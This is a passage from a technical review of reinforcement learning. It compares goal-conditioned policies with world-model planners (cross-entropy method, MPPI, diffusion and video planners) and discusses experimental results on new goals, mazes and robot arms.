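| Fit with 1, x and x² | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

A robot that starts on the left walks through position 1, collects the reward once and settles at position 2, where it earns nothing. More training wouldn't help, because this is the optimal policy for the fitted reward. If the reward were at position 0 instead, the fit would be 0.2 everywhere and the robot would gain nothing by moving. With the reward at position 1, adding x² as a third feature makes the fitted reward highest there, but only slightly higher than at position 0.

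The result also depends on how often each state occurs in the data. If 80% of the recorded states were at position 2 and 5% at each of the others, the line fitted to the original reward would slope downwards and the robot would go to position −2. The frequencies matter only when the reward lies outside the span of the features, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals it. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that w doesn't depend on the frequencies when the reward is inside the span.

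Forward-backward representations have the same weakness when d is small. Touati and Ollivier write that "any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0". In their grid maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, because compression blurred the reward over the neighbouring cells.

### How much the features limit these policies

Recent results differ on how much this matters in practice. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A grid with 104 states and four actions would need 416, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. But those rewards may not be ones that anyone wants, and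 Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 dimensions were enough for Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent sees only the screen.

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, tested the limit more directly by removing it. Their method calculates w in blocks, with the features for each block depending on the blocks before it. For example, once the first block has placed the reward in the top left corner, the next can use features that describe that corner in detail. In theory this can represent any way of encoding tasks, but the measured gain was moderate, such as a 15% relative improvement when a robot arm had to reach precise goals. They conclude that expressiveness wasn't the main constraint in the environments they tried. Better handling of offline data mattered more, and in some cases raised performance from almost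 no success to a satisfactory level.

More features can even make results worse. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) trained HILP in an ant maze with different numbers of dimensions (*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*). With least squares, success was 74.3% at 50 dimensions and 9.2% at 500. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated the errors exactly in a small grid world. As they added dimensions, successor features described the rewards better, but the learned values for the whole family of tasks became less accurate.

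Tu and colleagues change how the system chooses w without changing the trained networks. Least squares gives every state equal weight when fitting the reward, so many unrewarded states can outweigh the few rewarded ones. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts w so that rewarded states score above unrewarded ones, with a penalty for moving too far from that answer. In the same maze, success stayed between 79% and 88% at every number of dimensions. BLS can't help in the corridor with two features, since no straight line peaks at position 1. The large gains in the maze therefore suggest that the features could often express a useful reward and that least squares had failed to find it.

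On nine navigation and manipulation tasks from OGBench, a goal-conditioned policy built on the same representation as HILP succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 31.1% for HILP with least squares and 39.1% for HILP with BLS. So a policy that accepts other rewards doesn't have to be worse on average at reaching plain goals, though the goal-conditioned policy was still better on some manipulation tasks.

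A forward-backward representation is also hard to train, because the policy depends on F and F has to predict what that policy will do. Zheng and colleagues trained one in an environment with three states and three actions, and it still hadn't converged to the correct answer after 100,000 steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the future only under the recorded behaviour, then picks the best action for the new reward. It beat the original in eight of ten domains. On a four-legged robot the average return rose from 246 to 645, but on a task with a single cube, success rose only from 2% to 3%, compared with 30% for HILP. One-step FB improves on the recorded behaviour only once, so it may fall short when the best policy is very different from that behaviour.

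The overestimation that affects offline goal-conditioned learning occurs here too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward representations predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller or poorer, even though the resulting policies performed badly.

Other recent methods bring these policies closer to latent world models. *TD-JEPA* (2025) learns features by predicting long-term outcomes in latent space. When Tu and colleagues tested five representations on OGBench with physical states as input, TD-JEPA with BLS had the highest average, 45.3%. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) predicts only the next latent state, adds a term that keeps the features from collapsing, and gets results competitive with more complex methods. Sobal and colleagues train their world model in a similar way,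 so much the same objective can serve a planner or one of these policies.

*ABI* (2026) moves some of the decision back to test time. It scores short sequences of actions proposed by an existing policy, using a representation learned without rewards, then picks the best sequence or adjusts the actions to improve the score. The policy needs no retraining. This is still less than full planning, because the score comes from learned values instead of a prediction of each step.

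## How a planner turns a goal function into actions

A goal function scores outcomes but doesn't suggest any actions. To find some, a planner tries out action sequences in the world model and looks for one whose predicted outcome scores well. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a typical planning round in which the goal is an image:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state z₁ and the goal image into z_g.
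2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the latent states that would follow, ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ, aₜ), up to the planning horizon H.
4. The goal function scores each prediction. Here it is J = −‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², so a plan scores higher the closer its last predicted state is to the goal.
5. The planner draws new candidates that resemble the best ones, rolls them out and scores them, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
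6. The agent carries out the resulting plan, or only its first few actions.
7. The agent observes where it has ended up, and a new round begins.

Engineers call this cycle model predictive control. Each prediction in a rollout builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. Replanning limits this accumulation by starting each new rollout from a new observation.

### The cross-entropy method

A planner cannot try every plan, because even if each of 25 actions had only nine options, there would be about 7 × 10²³ sequences. Recent work on latent world models usually plans with the cross-entropy method, which samples a few hundred plans and uses the best to decide where to sample next.

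It treats a plan as a list of numbers and keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number. Usually every mean starts at 0 and every standard deviation at 1. In each iteration, the planner draws N plans from normal distributions with these values, scores them all, and keeps the K plans with the best scores, the "elites". It then refits the distributions to the elites:

μ ← (1/K) Σ a⁽ⁱ⁾, σ² ← (1/K) Σ (a⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ)²,

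where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th elite plan and both sums run over the elites. As the elites become more alike, σ shrinks and the search concentrates on one kind of plan. After the last iteration, Nam and colleagues execute the mean. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) instead takes the first action of the best sequence.

Nam and colleagues give each number in a plan its own spread. The planner in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) also estimates how the numbers vary together, so it can represent a pattern such as a longer first move going with a shorter second one. However, a plan of 25 two-dimensional moves has 50 numbers and therefore 1,275 variances and covariances, far more than 30 elites can determine.

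### Six plans for a moving point

Suppose a point starts at (0, 0) in an open plane and should end at g = (4, 0). A plan is two moves, and the world model has correctly learned to add each move to the current position. The goal function is J = −‖s₂ − g‖², where s₂ is the position after the second move. The planner has drawn six candidate plans and will keep two as elites.

| Plan | Moves | Predicted positions | Score: reach g | Score: reach g, avoid b |
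|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0), (2, 1) | (2, 0), (4, 1) | −1 | −11 |
| B | (2, −1), (1, 1) | (2, −1), (3, 0) | −1 | −21 |
| C | (1, 3), (2, −1) | (1, 3), (3, 2) | −5 | −5 |
| D | (2, 2), (3, −3) | (2, 2), (5, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| E | (−1, 1), (1, 2) | (−1, 1), (0, 3) | −25 | −25 |
| F | (1, −2), (1, −1) | (1, −2), (2, −3) | −13 | −13 |

For the original goal, the elites are A and B. Their mean is the plan (2, −0.5), (1.5, 1), which ends at (3.5, 0.5) and scores −0.5, better than either. The next batch of candidates would vary around this plan.

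Now suppose the point should also stay at least 1.5 away from b = (2, 0), which is directly on the way. The new goal function subtracts 10 for every predicted position closer to b than that. The six rollouts remain valid, so the planner only has to score them again, as in the last column. The elites are now C and D, and their mean is (1.5, 2.5), (2.5, −2). This plan goes up and around b, ends at (4, 0.5) and scores −0.25.

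The example also shows two weaknesses. Plans A and B agree on two of their four numbers, so the standard deviation of each drops to zero and later candidates can't vary them. Keeping more elites makes this less likely. Plan D passes 1.41 from b between its two positions, but the goal function checks only those positions, so it applies no penalty.

The mean of two good plans can also be a bad plan. Passing above b, with moves (2, 2) and (2, −2), gives a perfect score of 0, and so does the mirror-image plan that passes below it. The mean of these two plans goes straight through b and scores −10. With many candidates, later iterations will usually settle on one side, but Maes and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee the best plan and works poorly with many action dimensions.

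### Weighted averages and gradients

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, replaces the cut-off between elites and the rest with a weighted average of all the candidates:

μ ← Σ wᵢ a⁽ⁱ⁾, with wᵢ ∝ exp(Jᵢ / T).

The temperature T sets how much more weight the best candidates get than the others. For the original goal and T = 1, plans A and B each get 42% of the weight, D gets 15% and C gets less than 1%. The averaged plan ends at about (3.73, 0.28) and scores −0.15. With T = 10, even plan F gets 8%. The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores, and *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) used 4 on Push-T and 64 in its other environments.

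In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for such experiments, MPPI updates the mean of the sampling distribution but not its spread. The platform can also apply the weights to only the best candidates, which makes MPPI more like the cross-entropy method.

If the world model and the goal function are both differentiable, the planner can calculate how to change each action to raise the score. In the example, the gradient of J with respect to either move is 2(g − s₂). If both moves start at zero, the gradient for each is (8, 0). With a step size of 0.25, both moves become (2, 0) and the point lands exactly on the target.

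This is much faster than sampling, but it fails once b is off limits. The plan passes through b, and the penalty doesn't change when the position shifts slightly, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction for avoiding b. A gradient-based planner needs a penalty that grows smoothly as the position gets closer to b, while sampling works with either kind of penalty.

### 45,000 predictions for 25 actions

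Nam and colleagues use 300 candidates, 30 iterations and 30 elites. Each candidate consists of five blocks of five actions, and the model predicts the effect of a whole block at once. One planning round therefore takes

300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions

and produces 25 actions, or 1,800 predictions per action. A goal-conditioned policy needs 25 passes through its network for the same stretch.

*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) includes a harder setting with a planning horizon twice as long. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) uses a much smaller search but replans after every two-action block, starting each search from the previous plan.

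| Planner | Candidates | Iterations | Model steps | Predictions per round | Actions before replanning | Predictions per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 300 | 30 | 5 | 45,000 | 25 | 1,800 |
| Maes and colleagues, outside Push-T | 300 | 10 | 5 | 15,000 | 25 | 600 |
| *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* | 128 | 30 | 5 | 19,200 | 25 | 768 |
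| *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, harder setting, Push-T | 300 | 30 | 10 | 90,000 | 50 | 1,800 |
| *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, five-step horizon | 100 | 3 | 5 | 1,500 | 2 | 750 |

Frequent replanning doesn't have to increase total computation. The last planner in the table checks its position after every two actions, yet it makes fewer predictions per action than one that executes 25 actions without checking.

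A planner's speed depends on how many predictions it must make in sequence, rather than in total, and on the size of its model. A graphics processor can handle all 300 candidates in parallel, so a round of Nam and colleagues' planner needs only 150 predictions in sequence. Maes and colleagues' planner finishes a round in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a latent world model that uses about 200 times as many tokens to represent each image. Even a fast planner is slow compared with a policy, though, as the timings from the two-room task showed.

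Simplifying the plan also saves computation. For a navigation task, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* assumes that the route is a straight line. The planner then chooses only one overall movement and divides it among the time steps, so 120 candidates in a single iteration are enough. However, a single plan can't go around a corner.

### Generating the whole trajectory

The planners above choose actions and use the model to predict the states. Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) generates states and actions together. In their tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) explain Diffuser as sampling from the product of a diffusion model of recorded trajectories, p(τ), and a factor for the goal. This is the rule of Du and Kaelbling described earlier.

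The trajectory model p is a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to recorded trajectories. To make a plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a trajectory is left. If the goal is a state, the planner fixes the first state at the current state and the last at the goal while the network fills in the rest. For other goals, a second model estimates the score of the unfinished trajectory, and the planner uses the gradient of that estimate at each step to move the trajectory towards a better score.

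The planner works out all the steps of the plan together, so a problem near the end can still change the beginning. The plan also stays close to the recordings, which makes it more likely to be feasible but biases it towards common routes.

Dai and Du also point out a problem that arises only in environments that involve chance. Suppose a short route crosses a bridge that holds half the time, and a long route is always safe. The bridge holds in every trajectory that takes the short route and reaches the goal, so a planner that samples successful trajectories can propose the short route as if the bridge were reliable.

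Diffuser's successors are meant to build long plans from short recordings. Du and Kaelbling found that in a maze, with few training episodes, a trajectory model split into chunks of eight steps predicted trajectories from unseen starting states more accurately than a single model of whole trajectories. Making the chunks fit together is difficult. Suppose every recording passes an obstacle either on the left or on the right. If the first chunk of a plan goes left and the last goes right, the chunks between them may average the two routes and run into the obstacle, as the average of the two detours around b does.

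*Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (Mishra, He and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding a search that resembles the cross-entropy method. While removing noise, the method keeps a batch of candidate plans, estimates what each would look like when finished, and ranks them by how plausible their chunks are. It then replaces the worst with copies of the best. It also repeatedly adds noise back and removes it, which lets a choice in one chunk influence distant ones. In mazes and a simulated room with objects, it was trained on trajectories of up to 4 seconds and produced plans of up to 10 seconds. On seven manipulation tasks, it matched methods that had more information or longer training data.

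This search is slow. Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, look for a cheaper way to make the chunks agree. They define a single energy for the whole plan, which is lower for better plans:

E = Σₖ ‖xₖ − μₖ(cₖ)‖² / 2σ².

Here xₖ holds the current states of chunk k, cₖ holds the states at its ends, μₖ(cₖ) is the network's prediction for the chunk given those ends, and σ depends on the amount of noise left. The full version also gives less weight to states that several chunks share. Lowering E adjusts the inside of each chunk to fit its ends, and the ends to fit the inside. Earlier methods that average or overwrite the overlapping parts don't adjust the ends to fit the inside. In a small test with two valid routes, both approaches worked for plans of four steps, but the older one became much less reliable at 12. On several of OGBench's stitching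 tasks, Sun and colleagues' method had the highest success rates and was nearly as fast as the simpler methods.

### Planning in video

If the states are images, the trajectory is a video. UniPi, another of the planners that Dai and Du describe, takes the current frame o₀ and an instruction g, generates a video of the task being done, and then works out the actions:

p(video, actions | o₀, g) = p(o₁, …, o_T | o₀, g) × Πₜ p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁).

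One type of planner combines a video diffusion model with an inverse dynamics model, a small network that infers which action leads from one frame to the next. Only the inverse dynamics model depends on the robot, so the video model can learn from recordings of many tasks and many robots. However, if the generated video shows something the robot can't do, there is no correct action for the inverse dynamics model to infer.

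UniPi is only partly a planner in the sense used so far, because its video model takes the instruction as an input. An unfamiliar instruction can therefore cause errors, as it can in a policy. Later systems separate the parts further. In one, a language model proposes subgoals, a video model shows how to reach them, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions, while repeated adjustments keep the three consistent. Video language planning runs a tree search over possible videos, in which a vision-language model suggests steps and evaluates the results, and a video model predicts what each step leads to. DreamZero, the robot model that did best on the unfamiliar activities described earlier, predicts both video and actions in one network and also takes the instruction as an input.

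### Paying in advance or at each decision

Dai and Du put policies and planners in one framework by writing the energy of a trajectory as a sum:

E(τ) = −Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − Σ log π₀(aₜ | sₜ) − J(τ)/T.

The first term penalises trajectories that are unlikely in the environment. The second penalises actions that are unusual under a reference behaviour π₀, and it drops out if all actions are equally acceptable. The third, J, encodes the goal, including any penalties and constraints. A planner searches for a low-energy trajectory at each decision. It keeps the three terms separate, so a new goal changes only J.

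In their account, a policy amortises planning by doing the work once, during training, for a given reward. A goal-conditioned policy extends this to a range of rewards, one for each goal in its goal space. This works well when the same kinds of goals recur and actions have to be fast, but poorly when each goal is different, because the work done in training may not apply to the next goal.

Adding a term is easy, but Dai and Du note that the combination works only if the terms are accurate, their relative scales are right, and the search can handle their sum.

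### The argument for planners in four premises

The case for planners on new goals can now be stated as an argument:

1. The environment's dynamics do not depend on the goal.
2. The learned model has captured those dynamics wherever the new goal leads.
3. The goal function scores the predictions correctly.
4. The search finds a good plan in time.

If all four premises hold, a planner should do well on any achievable goal that a goal function can express, even if nobody thought of that goal during training. The premises don't have to hold perfectly, because a planner can recover from small prediction errors when it replans, and its plan only has to be good enough. The first premise concerns the environment itself. The other three depend on the particular model, goal function and search, so only experiments can show whether they hold.

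In most of the experiments so far, the first premise is true by construction. For example, the simulator computes the T-shaped block's motion from the contact and the push, without using the goal. In their analysis of when models generalise, Nam and colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that this dependence is the same for training and test goals.

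The premise also makes relabelling legitimate, so it doesn't favour planners by itself. But a planner uses it at test time too, to apply the same predictions to a goal that no one had specified before.

Dynamics can appear to depend on the goal when the agent's observations leave something out. A single image of the two rooms shows the point's position but not its speed. If the point had momentum, and the recorded agents moved faster when their goals were far away, the same image and action would lead to different next positions for near and distant goals. Adding the missing quantity to the state fixes this, as does giving the model several recent frames from which to infer it. Maes and colleagues' model uses three frames for pushing and for moving a cube, but only one in the two-room task, where the point has no momentum.

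### When others respond to the goal

The premise is least secure when the environment contains other agents. Suppose a guard controls the door between the two rooms. Let b be the guard's action, and let μ(b | s) be the probability that the guard takes it in state s. The dynamics that the agent faces are then

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b p(s′ | s, a, b) μ(b | s).

If the guard responds only to the state, it is part of the environment and the premise holds. The premise fails if the guard's behaviour, μ(b | s, g), also depends on the agent's goal.

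For example, suppose most of the recorded agents wandered near the door without trying to cross, and the guard left it open 90% of the time. A new agent has to reach the other room, and someone has told the guard, who now leaves the door open only 20% of the time. The planner still predicts that its route will work 90% of the time. More recordings of wandering agents wouldn't help, because they would confirm the 90%. The planner can also underestimate the chance that the door will be open. If a helpful colleague opens it for anyone who needs to cross, the planner may take a long detour unnecessarily.

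How much this matters depends on how the other agent learns the goal. If the guard guesses it from the agent's movements, the guard's response depends on those movements and not on the goal itself. A model given enough of the recent past can learn to predict that response, provided the recordings include agents that headed straight for the door. The planner might even find that approaching along the wall keeps the door open. If the guard instead learns the goal some other way, such as from an announcement, the agent's movements don't reveal what the guard knows, so the state would have to include the guard's knowledge.

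Policies trained on relabelled data have the same problem. A run that happened to end in the other room doesn't show what the guard would have done if that room had been the announced goal.

A natural fix is to give the world model the goal as an additional input, so that it can predict how others will respond. This can work for goals that resemble those in the recordings. However, the planner then loses its main advantage, a model that does not take the goal as input. A new goal is now unfamiliar to the model, so the planner has the same problem as the policy. A separate model of the other agent's aims might do better. If it were right about what a guard wants, such as to keep people out, it could predict how the guard would respond to a goal the guard had never encountered.

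## Experiments that compare policies and planners

If all four premises hold, a planner should reach new goals, but a policy might reach them too. To decide between the two designs, researchers have to give both the same task and, ideally, the same data. Sobal and colleagues come close to this in small navigation tasks. In most comparisons on harder tasks, the policy and the planner also differ in training data, network size or computing time, and several of the systems combine a policy with a planner.

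### Six methods in two rooms

Sobal and colleagues generated 23 reward-free datasets in two navigation environments. In the two-room task, they started from the standard dataset and changed one property at a time. Four of their six methods are goal-conditioned policies: behaviour cloning (GCBC), value learning (GCIQL), a pair of policies in which one sets subgoals for the other (HIQL), and contrastive learning (CRL). The fifth, HILP, is a policy that follows directions in a latent space. The sixth, PLDM, is a planner that searches with MPPI and replans after every step. Its goal function sums the latent distance to the goal over all steps of a plan, so plans that arrive early score better.

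The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for the standard data and for a dataset of the same size in which every trajectory stays in one room.

| Method | Standard data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6 | 34.4 |

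With the standard data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that well-directed trajectories help the policies but do little for a world model, which learns only dynamics. The planner failed on one trip in five, even though it had 3 million recorded steps from an environment with one wall and no momentum. Few of these trips are really new, because the recorded trajectories are long enough to cross both rooms and many of them do. So at least one of the premises about the model, the goal function and the search held only roughly, even on trips similar to those in the data.

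In the second dataset, the hard case from earlier, no recording shows a point crossing the doorway. The four goal-conditioned policies lost 70 to 78 percentage points and the planner lost 45, which left the planner ahead of all four. Its lead over HIQL is uncertain because HIQL's results had a standard deviation of 14 points across only three runs.

HILP achieved a perfect score, 66 points above the planner, without searching at test time, even though it had to cross a doorway that no training trajectory had crossed. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the structure of its latent space explains this result, but they didn't test that hypothesis. The experiment is evidence against training a policy only on goals from the same trajectory, but it doesn't show that a policy needs search to reach new goals.

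### Shorter, noisier and smaller datasets

In another series of datasets, Sobal and colleagues shortened the trajectories from 91 steps to 64, 32 and 16, and added more of them to keep the total near 3 million transitions. No 16-step trajectory covers the longest trips from start to finish. The goal-conditioned policies failed on the short trajectories, as expected if their training never includes distant goals. HILP still did well, and the planner did better than the goal-conditioned policies. Drawing training goals at random from other trajectories didn't help the policies. Sobal and colleagues think they might benefit from the more selective method of Ghugare and colleagues, which borrows goals only from trajectories that pass nearby.

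Making the recorded movements more random had a similar effect. Trajectories in the standard data span about 28 pixels on average, compared with about 10 for purely random movement. As the share of directed trajectories fell towards zero, the goal-conditioned policies got much worse, while HILP and the planner were the most robust. A random step is as informative about the dynamics as a directed one, so the randomness does little harm to the world model.

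These tests cover unseen pairings and longer distances, two of the five kinds of novelty. The recorded points start anywhere in the square, so the goal positions are familiar. None of the two-room tests requires a method to reach a position outside the region that the data cover.

The planner also needed the least data. With only a few thousand transitions (a few dozen trajectories), it succeeded on almost half of the trips, more than any other method. HILP needed more data than the other policies before it did well. This test mainly measures how efficiently each method learns, but it is also relevant to new goals, because most pairs of start and goal don't appear in a few dozen trajectories.

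### Fleeing instead of reaching

One experiment uses a goal that lies outside the goal space. A second agent chases the point along the shortest path, and the point has to stay at least 1.4 pixels away from it for 100 steps. Sobal and colleagues used the models trained on the standard data without further training. They flipped the sign of the planner's goal function, so that it looked for plans that ended far from the chaser in latent space, and reversed the direction that HILP's policy follows. They repeated the test with chasers of different speeds. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance.

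This is direct evidence that goal functions are flexible, but the comparison is narrow. Sobal and colleagues left out the four goal-conditioned methods because, by definition, those can only reach a goal. That is true of the policies, but GCIQL also learns the value of each action for reaching a given position, and an agent could flee by choosing the action with the lowest value for reaching the chaser's position. The experiment did not test how well that would work.

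The chase also requires less of the world model than it may seem to. The model's input images don't show the chaser. At each step, the planner treats the chaser's current position as a fixed place to avoid, and it adjusts to the chaser's movement only by replanning. A planner that had to predict how the chaser would respond would face the problem of the guard at the door.

### New mazes

The last of these experiments concerns new environments. Sobal and colleagues generated mazes by placing walls at random on a 4 by 4 grid. The point now has momentum, and its actions are accelerations. They trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, always with 1 million transitions in total from random actions. They then tested the methods on 40 mazes absent from training, with start and goal at least three cells apart.

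The planner did best, even after training on only five mazes, and the policies mostly failed. For the methods trained on five mazes, Sobal and colleagues also sorted the test mazes by how many cells differed from the most similar training maze. As that number rose, every method except the planner got worse. In a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded on 97% to 100% of trips, so steering wasn't the difficulty.

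The result shows that a world model can still work when the walls change, if its input includes the walls. The model receives a picture of the maze, so it can learn that a wall stops the moving point and apply this to a wall in a new place, whereas a policy has to work out a whole new route from the picture. The goals in this experiment are ordinary positions, so the result doesn't show that planners handle new goals better.

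Some of PLDM's advantage may also come from its network architecture. In the two-room task, it used the same encoder as the other methods. For the mazes, Sobal and colleagues gave it a small convolutional network of about 54,000 parameters that keeps a 26 by 26 map of the maze and predicts each part of the map from its surroundings. Such a network automatically applies what it learns about a wall in one corner to the other corners.

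Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple navigation tasks and that their results may not apply to physical robots, though they expect their findings about data quality to hold. The dynamics are also deterministic, so a planner never has to choose between a risky route and a safe one. Evaluating the planner took about 100 times as long as evaluating the policies.

### Unseen pairings with a robot arm

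The advantage on unseen pairings also appears in harder tasks with images. In *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built four simulated scenes in which a robot arm pushes a cube with a tool, fetches a brush from a drawer and draws with it, sorts coloured cubes, or rearranges blocks in a puzzle. A scene with N starting arrangements and N goal arrangements has N² possible start-goal pairs, but the training data contain demonstrations for only N of them, 300 for each. The four scenes together have 18 seen pairs and 82 unseen ones. The demonstrations include all the pieces of behaviour that the unseen pairs require, so these pairs test whether a method can combine them.

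The planner uses a video diffusion model trained on short clips cut from the demonstrations. At test time, it generates three to six overlapping clips at once and adjusts them until the end of each matches the start of the next. The first frame must match the current image and the last must match the goal image. An inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from the video. Because the training clips are short random excerpts, the video model doesn't learn which final goal belongs to which start.

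The table gives percentage success rates, first on seen pairs and then on unseen pairs. GCDP is a goal-conditioned diffusion policy, which outputs several actions at a time. CompDiffuser is an earlier method that also plans by joining clips.

| Scene | GCBC | GCDP | CompDiffuser | Planner of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 85 / 13 | 96 / 42 | 60 / 51 | 97 / 96 |
| Drawer | 30 / 7 | 50 / 18 | 20 / 18 | 53 / 52 |
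| Cubes | 26 / 5 | 60 / 24 | 32 / 34 | 64 / 65 |
| Puzzle | 19 / 0 | 47 / 12 | 10 / 9 | 50 / 50 |

The new planner and GCDP perform nearly equally on the seen pairs, so the planner's large lead on the unseen pairs can't come from a generally better grip or better vision. The planner's success rate fell very little when the pairing was new, while GCDP's fell by more than half in every scene.

CompDiffuser's success rate also dropped very little on unseen pairs, but it was lower to begin with. In the puzzle, its success rate on unseen pairs was 9%, slightly below GCDP's 12%. A third planner, DiffCollage, joins clips by averaging their overlapping parts while they are still noisy. It produced blurred frames and failed on almost every task, seen or unseen. Planning helped these systems apply a skill to a new pairing, but only if they could generate a usable plan.

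All the methods learned from the same demonstrations, but the planner used more computation. It relies on large video networks and takes 17 to 62 seconds to generate a plan. Zhang and colleagues also set the number of clips by hand, which gives the planner some information about the length of the task. The four policies they tested all imitate demonstrations, two from goal images and two from written instructions. None of them learns values or adds goals from other trajectories, so the results don't show how much those remedies would narrow the gap.

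Zhang and colleagues also tested their planner on a real arm with two seen and two unseen pairs. The planner succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on the seen pairs and 18 of 20 on the unseen ones. The only other method tested was DiffCollage, so the test doesn't compare the planner with a policy.

### Planning towards a goal image on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares a planner with a policy on real robots. Its world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, builds on a billion-parameter encoder trained on a large collection of videos. With the encoder frozen, a second network of about 300 million parameters learned to predict the encoding of the next video frame from the movement of a robot arm. This network was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people operating robot arms by remote control. The recordings were not labeled with the task or whether it succeeded.

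The goal is an image, and the planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, replanning after every movement. The policy in the comparison is Octo, a vision-language-action model that also accepts goal images. Octo was trained on Droid with relabelled goals taken from up to 20 steps ahead. Without further training, both systems controlled robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, making ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The table shows the average success rates.

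| Task | Octo (policy) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, did better on every task that involved an object, but the two systems were trained on very different data. Octo, the policy, started from a model trained on over a million robot trajectories and was then trained on all of Droid. V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000 of Droid's trajectories, but its encoder was trained on far more varied video. The laboratories were also new, so the results don't separate the effect of new goals from the effect of new surroundings.

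A second comparison in *V-JEPA 2* suggests that search alone doesn't explain the planner's lead. It used the same planning method with Cosmos, a video-generation model that had trained on 20 million hours of video before learning from Droid. In the second laboratory, this planner reached positions 80% of the time and grasped a box 20% of the time, but it never grasped a cup or picked up and placed either object. The Octo policy did about as poorly on the four object tasks in that laboratory, succeeding 10% of the time on three of them and never grasping the box.

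This comparison doesn't show which world model is more accurate, because the planner tried only 80 candidates per round with Cosmos, compared with 800 with V-JEPA 2-AC. Even so, choosing one action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. At that speed, a full pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos would take over an hour.

Both planners looked only one step ahead. This was enough for picking up and placing because the robot also received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot pursued the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final one for 4. The pictures divided the task into stages in advance, so each stage only required moving towards the next picture. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the task would require longer plans without them. The world model was also sensitive to camera position. The researchers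 tried several positions by hand and kept one that worked well in all the experiments, which may have favoured the planner.

### A policy that proposes and a model that checks

The remaining comparisons involve systems that combine the two designs. An early example is GOPlan, by Wang and colleagues. It trains a goal-conditioned policy and a small group of world models, then plans in those models towards goals from the same trajectory and from others. GOPlan discards imagined trajectories on which the models' predictions disagree and trains the policy on the rest. At test time, it uses the policy alone, without planning.

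A variant, GOPlan2, also plans at test time. For each decision, the policy proposes 20 first actions. The models simulate each one in ten separate 20-step rollouts, with the policy choosing all the later actions, and the agent then executes a weighted average of the 20 proposals. This requires about 4,000 predictions. The policy receives the goal as an input throughout, so if it responds badly to a new goal, the planner has only bad proposals to average.

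Wang and colleagues reused four task groups from the tests of GOAT, including the one in which the right side of a table is familiar and the left side is new. They measured the average return, which is higher the sooner the object reaches its goal and the longer it stays there. Planning at test time raised the return from 26.9 to 34.2 on the familiar side, and from 26.9 to 34.1 when the start, the goal or both were on the left.

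Wang and colleagues' figures show a clear benefit from planning, and both versions use the same policy and models. They present this as evidence that world models help with unseen goals, but the benefit was just as large on familiar goals, so planning seems to have improved control in general.

The comparison with GOAT is less reliable. GOAT scored 38.9 on familiar goals, which looks better than GOPlan2, and about 24 on the three new tasks, which looks much worse. However, Wang and colleagues copied those figures from GOAT's paper. The methods they ran themselves, including older policies with no special means of handling new goals, scored almost the same on familiar and new tasks. If the new tasks were hard in the intended way, at least some of those policies should have done worse on them. The two sets of tests may have differed in some way unrelated to the planner or GOAT.

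### Searching with a function that has learned the goals

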